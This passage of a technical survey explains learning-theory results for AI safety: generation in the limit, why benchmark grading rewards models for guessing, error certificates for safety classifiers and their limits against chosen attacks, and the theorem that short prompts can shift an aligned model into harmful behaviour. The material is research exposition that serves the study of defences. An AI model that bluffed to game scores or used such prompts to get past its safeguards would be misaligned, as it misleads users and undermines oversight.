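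Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is possible for every list of languages. This is surprising because Gold showed in 1967 that the related task of naming the target is impossible in general. Suppose one candidate contains all positive whole numbers, and each of the others leaves out a single number. Whenever the learner names the full set, the adversary can withhold some number until the learner names the set without it, and then reveal that number. If this goes on forever, the learner never settles on an answer. A generator, however, can output the number after the largest one revealed so far, which is always valid once the adversary has revealed any number above the missing one.

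The general algorithm in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) uses the same idea. It tracks *critical* languages, which fit all the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. The generator outputs a string from the last critical language it has found. After finitely many rounds, the examples have ruled out every earlier language that doesn't contain the whole target, so the target is critical. Any critical language further down the list then lies inside the target, so its strings are valid.

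The theorem gives no bound on when the last mistake occurs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this time can depend on both the target and the order of the examples.

### Counting the mistakes

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold count a generator's mistakes instead of asking when the last one occurs. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose two languages have exactly a million strings in common, and the adversary reveals those first. The generator can output shared strings until they run out. It must then choose a string from one of the languages, and the adversary can make the other one the target, so the generator makes its only mistake after a million rounds.

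Their generator applies the weight-doubling method described earlier, with languages in place of judging rules. It outputs the unrevealed string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After each new string is revealed, the generator eliminates the languages that don't contain that string and doubles the weight of each remaining language that doesn't contain its own output.

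This example has four languages, A, B, C and D. String p belongs to A, B and C, string q to A, B and D, and string r to A and D. Every other string belongs to only one language, and each language has infinitely many such strings. The target is D, and the adversary reveals q, then r, then the strings that belong only to D.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D | Generator's output | Revealed string | Mistake |
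|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | p (total 3, tied with q) | q | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | r (total 3) | r | No |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | One of D's own (total 2) | One of D's own | No |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | One of D's own (total 2) | One of D's own | No |

A generator that counted the remaining languages without doubling any weights could make three mistakes here. In round 2, p and r would be tied at two languages each, so the generator might output p again. In round 3, A's strings would be tied with D's, so it might output one of A's.

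If the target is C and the doubling generator breaks ties the other way, it makes two mistakes. It outputs q, the adversary reveals p, and the weights become 1, 1, 2 and 0. String q is then tied with C's strings at a total of 2, so the generator may output q again. This second mistake raises C's weight to 4. A third would raise it to 8, which is impossible because the sum of the four weights never exceeds its initial value of 4.

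The earlier bound of log2 N mistakes, rounded down, therefore holds for N languages too. For every N, an adversary can force that many mistakes on some class of N languages by following a tree much like Littlestone's. Particular classes may allow far fewer, and Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold leave open whether generation has its own counterpart of the Littlestone dimension.

For a finite list, the doubling generator also stops making mistakes as early as any generator can guarantee. Groups of languages from the list may share infinitely many strings or only finitely many. Once the generator has seen more strings than the largest finite overlap contains, it makes no further mistakes.

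The bound can also allow for bad examples. If M of the revealed strings don't belong to the target language, a version of the algorithm that lowers weights instead of setting them to zero makes at most 2(M + log2 N) mistakes. With a million languages and 100 bad examples, the bound is 239 mistakes.

### Few mistakes or early convergence

If the list is infinite, the mistake bound has to depend on the target's position i in the list. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold give the i-th language an initial weight of 1/i² and double the number of languages under consideration each round. The generator then makes at most about 3·log2 i + 0.72 mistakes, or about 60 if the target is the millionth language.

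Those mistakes may come late. An earlier algorithm by Charikar and Pabbaraju bounds the time of the last mistake in terms of i and the largest finite overlap between the i-th language and those before it. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* proves that limiting the number of mistakes can conflict with stopping them early. For some lists, any generator that always makes its last mistake about that early must make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

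In the hard list, all later languages share a long run of strings with the first language, a much longer run with the second, and so on. The adversary reveals these runs in order. At the end of the first run, the generator can output a string that only the first language contains, or one that all the later languages contain but the first does not. If it chooses a string from the later languages, the adversary makes the first language the target, and the mistake comes too late for the convergence guarantee. If it stays with the first language, its output is a mistake for every later language. The same choice recurs at the end of each run, so a generator that always stays with the earlier language makes about a million mistakes when the target is the millionth language.

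### How many examples it takes

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) study how many examples a generator needs before it can no longer make a mistake. For a finite list of languages, this number is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap between them, and it can be huge even when the languages are simple. Their paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, has the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

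Their most extreme result concerns *context-free grammars*, sets of rewriting rules like those that define the syntax of programming languages. The researchers convert any computer program into two grammars that have exactly 2^t strings in common if the program halts after t steps. No algorithm can determine in general whether a program will halt, so no algorithm can take two such grammars and compute a sufficient number of examples.

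*Regular languages* are simpler, because a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise each one. The number of examples needed is computable here, but it can grow doubly exponentially. Some sets of four regular languages, whose machines have a number of states proportional to n, require more than 2^(n^4) examples. At n = 10, that number has over 3,000 digits. The requirement is still exponential for the narrower class of languages defined by counts of short substrings.

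The doubling generator makes at most two mistakes on any four languages, including these. But a developer who stopped training after a realistic number of examples couldn't be sure that both mistakes had already happened. The generator may also be impossible to run for some classes, because it has to find the string with the greatest total weight, and no program can always tell whether two context-free grammars share a string.

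### Avoiding a harmful set

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language to the game. The adversary reveals strings from both the target and the harmful language, each labelled with the language it comes from. The generator must eventually output only new strings that belong to the target but not to the harmful language. If there are only finitely many such strings, it must eventually output a special symbol every time, much like a permanent refusal.

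The two languages can overlap, so a string may appear first as ordinary text and only much later as harmful. This breaks Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which discards every candidate language that lacks a revealed string. The correct safe language lacks all the harmful strings, so the algorithm may discard it.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first prove that a learner can't always name the safe language, even with these labelled examples. Suppose the target contains all integers, the positive odd numbers are safe, and zero and the positive even numbers are harmful. The adversary decides about the negative numbers during the game. It waits until the learner names the safe set that includes all of them, and then reveals that −1 is harmful. It then waits until the learner names the set that includes everything from −2 downwards, reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on. If the learner ever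 fails to name the set that the adversary is waiting for, the adversary reveals no more negative numbers as harmful. That set is then the correct answer, and the learner never gives it from then on. Otherwise every negative number turns out to be harmful, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. A safety team that discovers disguised requests one at a time is in a similar position, but it only has to deal with disguises that people use.

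The paper's main theorem states that safe generation is at least as hard as naming the target in the ordinary game. Naming the target is impossible in general, so no safe generator works for every list. The proof runs a hypothetical safe generator on pairs of candidate languages and checks which of its two kinds of output it produces. If one candidate lies inside another, for example, removing the larger from the smaller leaves nothing, so the generator must eventually output only the special symbol. These outputs help to find the smallest candidate that fits the examples, which is the target.

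The impossibility result depends on infinite lists of candidate languages. With finitely many candidates for each language, a learner can eventually identify both languages and remove one from the other. A chatbot's responses also have a maximum length, so the sets of acceptable and harmful responses are finite, though extremely large. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a chatbot that avoids harmful text.

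### What the game lacks

These games have no prompts, so a generator may output any valid string. It could succeed by producing endless variations on "Open a window", while a chatbot has to respond to the request it receives. The earlier version with judging rules is closer to a chatbot in this respect, because each round begins with a request.

The generator in the game also keeps receiving correct examples forever, whereas a deployed model's weights are usually frozen. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) notes that the generator has no way to determine whether it has made its last mistake, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop training. The paper defines a stricter goal, in which the generator must eventually certify its own outputs. It may do so only when every language that still fits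 the examples contains all the strings it could now output. Some lists of languages allow generation in the limit but make this stricter goal impossible.

The most important limitation for refusals is that no player in the game tries to obtain a harmful output. The adversary chooses the examples but can't request a particular string, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak does request one, often from a model that has already learned that the string is forbidden. Even a theorem that safe generation is possible would therefore give no guarantee against jailbreaks.

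In the theory, a successful generator makes only finitely many mistakes, but chatbots continue to make false statements. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow mistakes to continue forever at a limited rate. For every positive rate up to 100%, they construct a collection of languages on which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees finitely many mistakes for any collection that fits in a list, even an infinite one, so all these collections are too large to list. Any collection of languages that computer programs can describe fits in a list, so the persistent errors of real models need a different explanation.

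### From generation to classification

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an error bound for systems that generate text. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In May 2025, for example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

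"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides plausible strings into V valid ones and E errors, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then compares generating text with deciding whether a string is valid. In this classification test, half of the strings come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every string, so it can act as the classifier by accepting a string as valid if its probability is above 1/E.

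If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that string with probability above 1/E, while the string makes up only 1/(2E) of the classification test. The string therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also reject valid strings. If these make up a share b of real text, they add b/2 to the classifier's error rate, since only half of its test consists of real text. The model's own output should fall below the threshold about as often as real text does, so with probability at least b − δ, where δ is the size of any mismatch. Valid strings can account for at most V/E of this probability, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least b − δ − V/E, must be errors. Adding both kinds of mistake gives

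generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ.

If the model receives prompts, V is the largest number of valid responses for any prompt, and E is the smallest number of erroneous responses for any prompt. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5% for such questions.

The bound is high only when valid strings are hard to tell from errors. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn. But a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model errs at least half the time if each continuation is correct equally often.

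### Facts that occur once

Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training text. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this share, here 20%, the *singleton rate*.

Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur only once in a random sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The classifier does no better than chance on those questions, so its overall error rate is about 10%. The inequality doubles this to 20%, before corrections.

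With N training examples, the full result is that, with probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ.

For 100 million statements, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. For a million statements it is 7.7% − δ, and for ten thousand it is vacuous, because the third term alone is about 90%.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 whose error rate, for 100 million statements, is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. That model has memorized every birthday in its training text, so it makes errors only about people who are missing from the text. The number of people who appear once serves only to estimate how many questions about missing people to expect.

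The singleton rate in the theorem is a share of statements, though the paper's introduction, which describes 20% of birthday facts as occurring once, could be read as meaning 20% of people. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are about people mentioned only once and the other 80 million are about 10 million people. The singleton rate is 20%, but two-thirds of the people in the text appear only once.

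The theorem also assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues say that the error rate may be higher when this assumption fails. But it could also be lower, for example if users mostly ask about famous people, because the model will have seen most of the answers many times.

### Calibration

The term δ measures *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster who predicts rain with an average probability of 30% is calibrated in a weak sense if it rains on 30% of days. Similarly, δ compares how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold with how often real text does.

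Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises a loss that is high when the model gives real text a low probability. Suppose the model's output is above the threshold 70% of the time, but real text only 60%. Slightly lowering the probabilities of all strings above the threshold, and raising the others to compensate, would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope under this rescaling. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, δ must be close to zero once the loss has reached a minimum.

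A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. A model that always responds "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If only 1% of the training responses are "I don't know", its δ is 99%, and the inequality allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They note that a program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

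This limits what the theorem implies for deployed chatbots, which are trained further after pretraining. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reprints, show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. When δ is large, the inequality may no longer give a useful lower bound.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that survive further training to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains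 hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving each question a stated confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer that is right with probability p is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

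The survey of tests shows that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from training for such scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under both kinds of grading.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. With the earlier losses of 100 for a leaked synthesis route and 1 for a needless refusal, the model should answer only if it assigns a probability above 100/101, or about 99%, to the question being permitted. A safety test that penalises only leaks has the opposite fault to the tests in the survey, because a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

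### What an observer can count

The hallucination theorem is easier to test than the results on generation in the limit because someone with access to the training text can count the singletons before asking the model anything. They can also estimate δ from samples of real text and model output. In the example with 100 million statements, if they found a δ of 1% and the pretrained model gave false answers to only 5% of a large random sample of questions, instead of at least 17%, one of the theorem's assumptions would almost certainly be wrong. Miao and Kearns studied hallucination, singleton rates and calibration empirically in 2025.

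By contrast, no finite record of outputs could contradict a theorem that a generator's mistakes eventually stop. The log2 N mistake bound could be tested only if someone could list the N candidate languages, and nobody has such a list for a chatbot. Counting singletons is a measurement problem, though a hard one in practice, because people state birthdays in many ways and the count has to recognise them all.

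The inequality doesn't apply directly to refusals. It allows any set of strings to count as errors, including harmful instructions, but it assumes that the training text contains none of them. Pretraining text does contain dangerous chemistry, and a synthesis route is harmful precisely when it is correct. Safety training also moves a model's responses away from those in its pretraining text, which can make δ large.

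A calibrated model that can't tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones will generate many unacceptable ones. A model can also fail despite being able to tell them apart, as Qwen did in most of its remaining failures in the experiments by Aziz and colleagues.

Turing's estimate, however, works for any random sample. A developer could sort a random sample of requests into kinds and count the kinds that occur only once. If those make up 5% of the sample, about 5% of future requests will be of a kind not in the sample. The estimate holds only while requests keep coming from the same source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of request.

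## Error certificates for safety classifiers

A safety classifier only has to label text as allowed or not, so PAC-type guarantees suit it better than they suit a model that writes answers. A developer can sometimes compute a *certificate* for a particular classifier, which is a numerical guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. An example would be a guarantee that the classifier will mislabel at most 20% of the responses it receives.

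### Why bounds based on VC dimension fail

Many safety classifiers are large neural networks. Their VC bounds are usually vacuous because VC dimension grows with the number of weights (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

The underlying problem is the flexibility of neural networks, which can often fit their training data even when the labels are random (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*). A network that can fit every labelling of 10,000 examples has a VC dimension of at least 10,000. Fitting the real labels is then no evidence that it has learned the rule, because it could have fitted any labels. A VC bound holds for every rule the network can represent, so it has to allow for settings of the weights that fit the training data but get new data wrong.

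### Counting bits instead of weights

The PAC guarantee for the chemistry rule required (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where N was the number of candidate rules. At most 2^k classifiers have a description of exactly k bits, so ln N is at most about 0.69k. If a classifier with an 80-bit description fits all its training data, about 6,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. If the description instead lists 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, the same guarantee requires about 9 trillion.

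A large network can have a short description if a short recipe produces its weights. The argument also works when the classifier makes some training errors. If a classifier is wrong on 27% of all cases, the probability that it errs on 10% or fewer of 792 random examples is at most about 2 × 10^−31. There are about 10^24 possible 80-bit descriptions, so the chance that even one classifier with that error rate and an 80-bit description does this well is below one in three million. Longer descriptions allow more classifiers, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the sample by luck.

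The developer doesn't have to choose the length in advance. A *PAC-Bayes bound* loosens as the learned model gets further from a choice fixed before the data were seen. Here that choice is a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, and each extra bit halves a model's share of the allowed failure probability. The developer must fix the code before looking at the sample, because otherwise they could assign the trained model a one-bit string afterwards and avoid almost all of the penalty for its complexity.

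### Bounds for pretrained language models

The first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models covered next-token prediction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 in a form that could be compressed to a very short description, and treated each document as one example. They certified that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. Without this compression, the bound for the same network was 100%. The compression also damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text.

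Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Their largest dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, which allowed much longer descriptions. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at about two bits per weight, they certified an error of at most 47.5% for the version with 7 billion weights and 58.26% for the one with 70 billion. These models write good text, but the bound covers only new draws of the next token in contexts that occur in the dataset. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduced a more compact code, with which the bounds improve as models grow and the amount of data stays the same.

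None of these bounds concern refusals. They limit the error in predicting the next word, so a model that correctly predicts the next word of a synthesis route has a lower error. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which were trained further for dialogue, had worse bounds than the originals. Zhu and colleagues certified something closer to useful behaviour, namely how often a fine-tuned model solves tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Their guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

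### Certifying a safety classifier

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the method to safety classifiers. A generator, which can be one model or several, answers prompts from a fixed source. Its weights, system prompt and sampling settings do not change. The classifier reads each prompt and response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. The developer has n labelled pairs, drawn independently from the same source that the classifier will face in use. The bound requires no assumption about how the developer trains the classifier, and the developer uses the same n pairs for both training and certification.

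The method starts with an existing safety classifier and leaves its weights frozen. If the classifier's developers fixed those weights without using the sample, the weights are part of the code and add nothing to the description length. Only the *adaptor*, a small set of numbers that modifies the frozen classifier, adds to it.

LoRA, a standard type of adaptor, is still too large. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 training examples, LoRA adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. A list of all the labels would take only about 0.3 million bits, so even the smallest adaptor was large enough to store them all.

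Lamb and colleagues therefore use a far smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT. Its smallest form has one trainable number per layer, which sets how far that layer's weights move in directions fixed in advance. Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the classifiers they tested, has 32 layers. Rounding each number to −1, 0 or 1 takes two bits per layer, or 64 bits in total, and a scale factor shared by all layers adds 16, so the whole adaptor fits in 80 bits. An earlier design with a separate scale factor for each layer would need 576 bits.

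The certificate is the largest true error rate p that satisfies

kl(q‖p) ≤ (L·ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)) / n.

Here q is the error rate on the n training examples, L is the length of the description in bits, and β is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, which is 5% throughout the paper. The function kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how surprising a training error of q would be if the true error were p. (Lamb and colleagues write the bound in another form that gives the same value.)

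Suppose an 80-bit adaptor errs on 10% of its training examples. The code needs another 11 bits to state the description's length, so L is 91.

| | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the description, L·ln 2 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Charge for 95% confidence | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Total charge per example | 0.088 | 0.00024 |
| Certified error rate | 26.9% | 10.7% |

The charge for the description is the same in both columns, but the larger sample spreads it over about 380 times as many examples.

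### Results on five classifiers

Lamb and colleagues tested five classifiers with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights: two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard. The ranges below cover all five. They measured the test errors on separate examples, after compressing the adaptor by rounding.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
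|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open models | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | None (prompts only) | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certified upper bound on the error rate was 100% with standard LoRA and between 16.9% and 22.6% with LoRA-GT. On Egida, 792 examples were enough to certify an error rate below 40%. The Egida bounds are higher than those in the worked example mainly because the real classifiers make more errors.

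The size of the frozen classifier mattered much less than the size of the adaptor. On BeaverTails, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a certificate of 17.4% and the largest 16.9%. This fits the theory, because the bound includes no penalty for frozen weights, however many there are.

The smaller adaptors made the classifiers less accurate. On BeaverTails, test error with LoRA-GT was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with LoRA. Lamb and colleagues call the loss generally slight, but on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard's error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the gap between LoRA and LoRA-GT existed before rounding, so most of it comes from training so few numbers.

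Some certificates are also less informative than "non-vacuous" suggests. If 30% of the pairs in a dataset are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe has an error rate of 30%, so a certificate at that level wouldn't show that the classifier can distinguish safe pairs from unsafe ones. Lamb and colleagues also certify the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the classifier's predicted probability and the correct label (0 or 1). A classifier that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. All five Brier certificates on Egida are higher, between 0.307 and 0.337.

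### The alternative of a held-out test

An alternative is to test the finished classifier on labelled examples that were not used in training. The classifier is then fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so the bound needs no term for the length of its description and becomes kl(q‖p) ≤ ln(1/β)/n. If a classifier errs on 10% of 792 fresh examples, its true error rate is at most 12.8% with 95% confidence, compared with 26.9% under the compression certificate for the same error rate on 792 training examples.

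The main argument for the certificate is that a held-out test uses up labelled data that could have gone into training. Lamb and colleagues checked how much this matters by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they held out very little, the certificate was better by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. But the held-out test overtook it at around 10% on the two smallest datasets, or about 80 examples on Egida and 134 on OpenAI Moderation. On Aegis, holding out 1% was enough. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within three percentage points of each other.

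A held-out test can also bound the error of the more accurate LoRA classifiers, which the compression method can't certify. With LoRA, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard erred on 8.7% of Egida's 196 test examples. The held-out formula gives an upper bound of about 16% on its true error rate, after correcting for picking the best of six LoRA versions on the same test data. The certificate for the same model with LoRA-GT is 36.1%. On BeaverTails, the held-out bound is about 14.7% and the LoRA-GT certificate is about 17.4%. Holding out some data is therefore usually better for a developer who only wants a low guaranteed error rate.

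One practical advantage of the certificate is that it holds simultaneously for every adaptor the code can describe, so a developer can train many versions and choose among them using the same data. Recording a choice among a thousand configurations adds only 10 bits to the description. A held-out set, by contrast, loses its validity if the developer keeps adjusting the classifier to the test results without correcting for this reuse.

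However, the version with the best certificate is not always the most accurate. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the adaptor with the best certificate had a test error of 20.4%. The adaptor with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the training data had a test error of 16.8%, although it was trained on less data.

Lamb and colleagues also argue that held-out tests don't help explain why a classifier generalises, since two adaptors with the same test error get the same bound even if one is a thousand times longer. The compression result does show that a capable classifier needs very little extra information to adapt to a new set of safety labels. This is useful for research but doesn't change the errors a product's users encounter.

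The same accounting applies when a developer adapts a general-purpose model through its prompt. If the developer chooses the prompt after seeing the sample, the prompt counts towards the description. A 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 880 bits when every token takes the same number of bits. With 792 examples and a training error of 10%, the certified upper bound on error would be about 70%, which is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains better bounds by using a prior that assigns fewer bits to some prompts than to others.

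In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use held-out data for such classifiers instead. One of their two methods generates a fixed set of candidate prompts from training data. It then tests each on separate examples, discards those that might miss too many attacks, and picks the remaining one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. If no candidate passes, it returns none.

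### Two kinds of error

The certificates by Lamb and colleagues limit the total error rate, which combines missed harm with false alarms. If 5% of a product's responses are harmful, a classifier with a certified error rate of 17% could miss all of them and also raise false alarms on another 12% of responses.

Jawad and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting only the missed-attack rate. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses at most 5% of attacks, a developer needs to test it on 59 attacks, provided it catches them all. A developer who picks the best of ten prompts needs 104, because the allowed 5% chance of a wrong guarantee is divided equally among the ten. In tests on four datasets, the prompts they certified consistently stayed within the chosen limit on new examples. The datasets covered attempts to override a model's instructions, to reveal its system prompt and to obtain sensitive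 information.

### What voids a certificate

A certificate holds only for the source of examples it was computed on. Lamb and colleagues state that changing the generator, sampling settings, system prompt or mix of user prompts requires a new certificate. The BeaverTails certificates therefore apply to responses by Alpaca-7B, but not to another model's responses, even with the same classifier. Egida mixes responses from ten models, and its certificates don't apply to any one of them alone.

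Deployed products change in these ways all the time. If the correct labels stay the same, the earlier theorem about changing sources still gives some protection. If no set of prompt–response pairs changes in probability by more than 5 percentage points, a certificate of 17% rises to 22%. But such a limit is hard to establish for text, and a new model can easily exceed it.

A new certificate requires labelled examples from the new source. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the developer keeps the old adaptor, which was trained without these examples, the bound no longer needs a term for the length of the adaptor's description. The new certificate can therefore be an ordinary held-out test, which gives a tighter upper limit on the error rate than a bound that includes the term.

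Even the original certificate assumes that the frozen classifier was not trained on the sample, which outsiders can't easily check. If it was, its weights would depend on the data, and the developer could no longer assume that they add nothing to the error bound. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between their datasets and the training data of Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. But the datasets are public, so a developer who wants to be sure should collect new examples.

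A certificate's meaning also depends on the labels. Egida's correct label is the majority vote of five people, so its certificates bound how often the classifier disagrees with that majority. If the developer adopts a stricter policy, some of the old labels become wrong and the certificate no longer measures errors under the new policy.

### An average and an attacker's choice

An error certificate can cover a source of hostile prompts. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, and its certificates cover further attempts drawn at random from the same source. They don't cover a prompt written by someone who has studied the classifier in order to defeat it, because that prompt isn't a random draw from the source.

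An average error rate of 17% does not show whether the classifier will be wrong on the prompt such an attacker picks. The errors may all lie in a kind of request that ordinary users rarely send, as with the chemistry rule that failed only on fictional stories. When *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checked whole regions of harmful content instead of random examples, it found gaps in all three classifiers it tested.

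More data wouldn't solve this problem, because even with unlimited examples, the certificate would only approach the classifier's true average error, and the attacker would still choose from the cases the classifier gets wrong.

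## Theorems that harmful outputs remain reachable

Spelda and Stritecky argued that attackers can't predict a system's failures, but another group of theorems addresses whether those failures exist. Under various assumptions, these theorems show that some prompt can still produce harmful responses after safety training, or that filters can't catch every harmful prompt or response.

A proof that such a prompt exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a twelve-digit lock is still useful because a thief may need up to a trillion tries. Each theorem's implications for chatbots therefore depend on how hard the prompt is to find and whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

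### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, which gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's expected score is the average over the sentences it might generate next, so the score depends on the prompt.

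The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. In a model trained on both polite and abusive web forums, for example, one component might write like the abusive forums and have a small initial weight α, while the other writes like the polite forums and has weight 1 − α. Safety training reduces α.

A prompt changes these weights. If it contains a sentence that the badly behaved component is 100 times as likely as the other to produce, the odds in favour of the badly behaved component rise by a factor of 100. A component that starts with odds of one to a million reaches even odds after three such sentences, and 10,000 to one after five. The model then continues the text almost exactly as the badly behaved component would. The proof builds on the theory of in-context learning by Wies and colleagues, in which examples in a prompt reveal the task.

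The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The initial weight α is above zero.
- Each further sentence of text from the badly behaved component favours that component by a factor of more than e^β on (geometric) average, however much text came before. Wolf and colleagues call this β-distinguishability.
- The badly behaved component's expected score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

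Then for every ε above zero, some prompt lowers the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. A sufficient length for this prompt, in sentences, is

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β.

The researchers suggest, from experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, that ln(1/α) could lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The table starts from ln(1/α) = 18, a weight α of about one in 66 million, and sets ε at 0.1.

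| Initial weight of the badly behaved component | Sentences needed if β = 5 | Sentences needed if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 66 billion | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 66 trillion | 7.1 | 1.8 |

Cutting α by a factor of 1,000 adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the numerator of the formula. The prompt therefore grows by at most 1.4 sentences, because every sentence multiplies the odds, while the cut divides them only once.

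Other common safeguards also lengthen the prompt needed to produce harmful output, but they don't make such a prompt impossible. Generating 1,000 responses and returning the best-behaved one adds another ln 1,000 to the formula, the same as a thousandfold cut in α. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies give more weight to the well-behaved component, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

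### Tests of the mixture theory

The main experiments used Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023, and a public collection of statements expressing each side of two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the undesired side of a trait and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved component.

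As the original model read more text from the stand-in, its responses became more like the stand-in's. The fitted values of α and β implied that this change would take about three sentences, close to the observed length. A default safety prompt delayed it by about one sentence.

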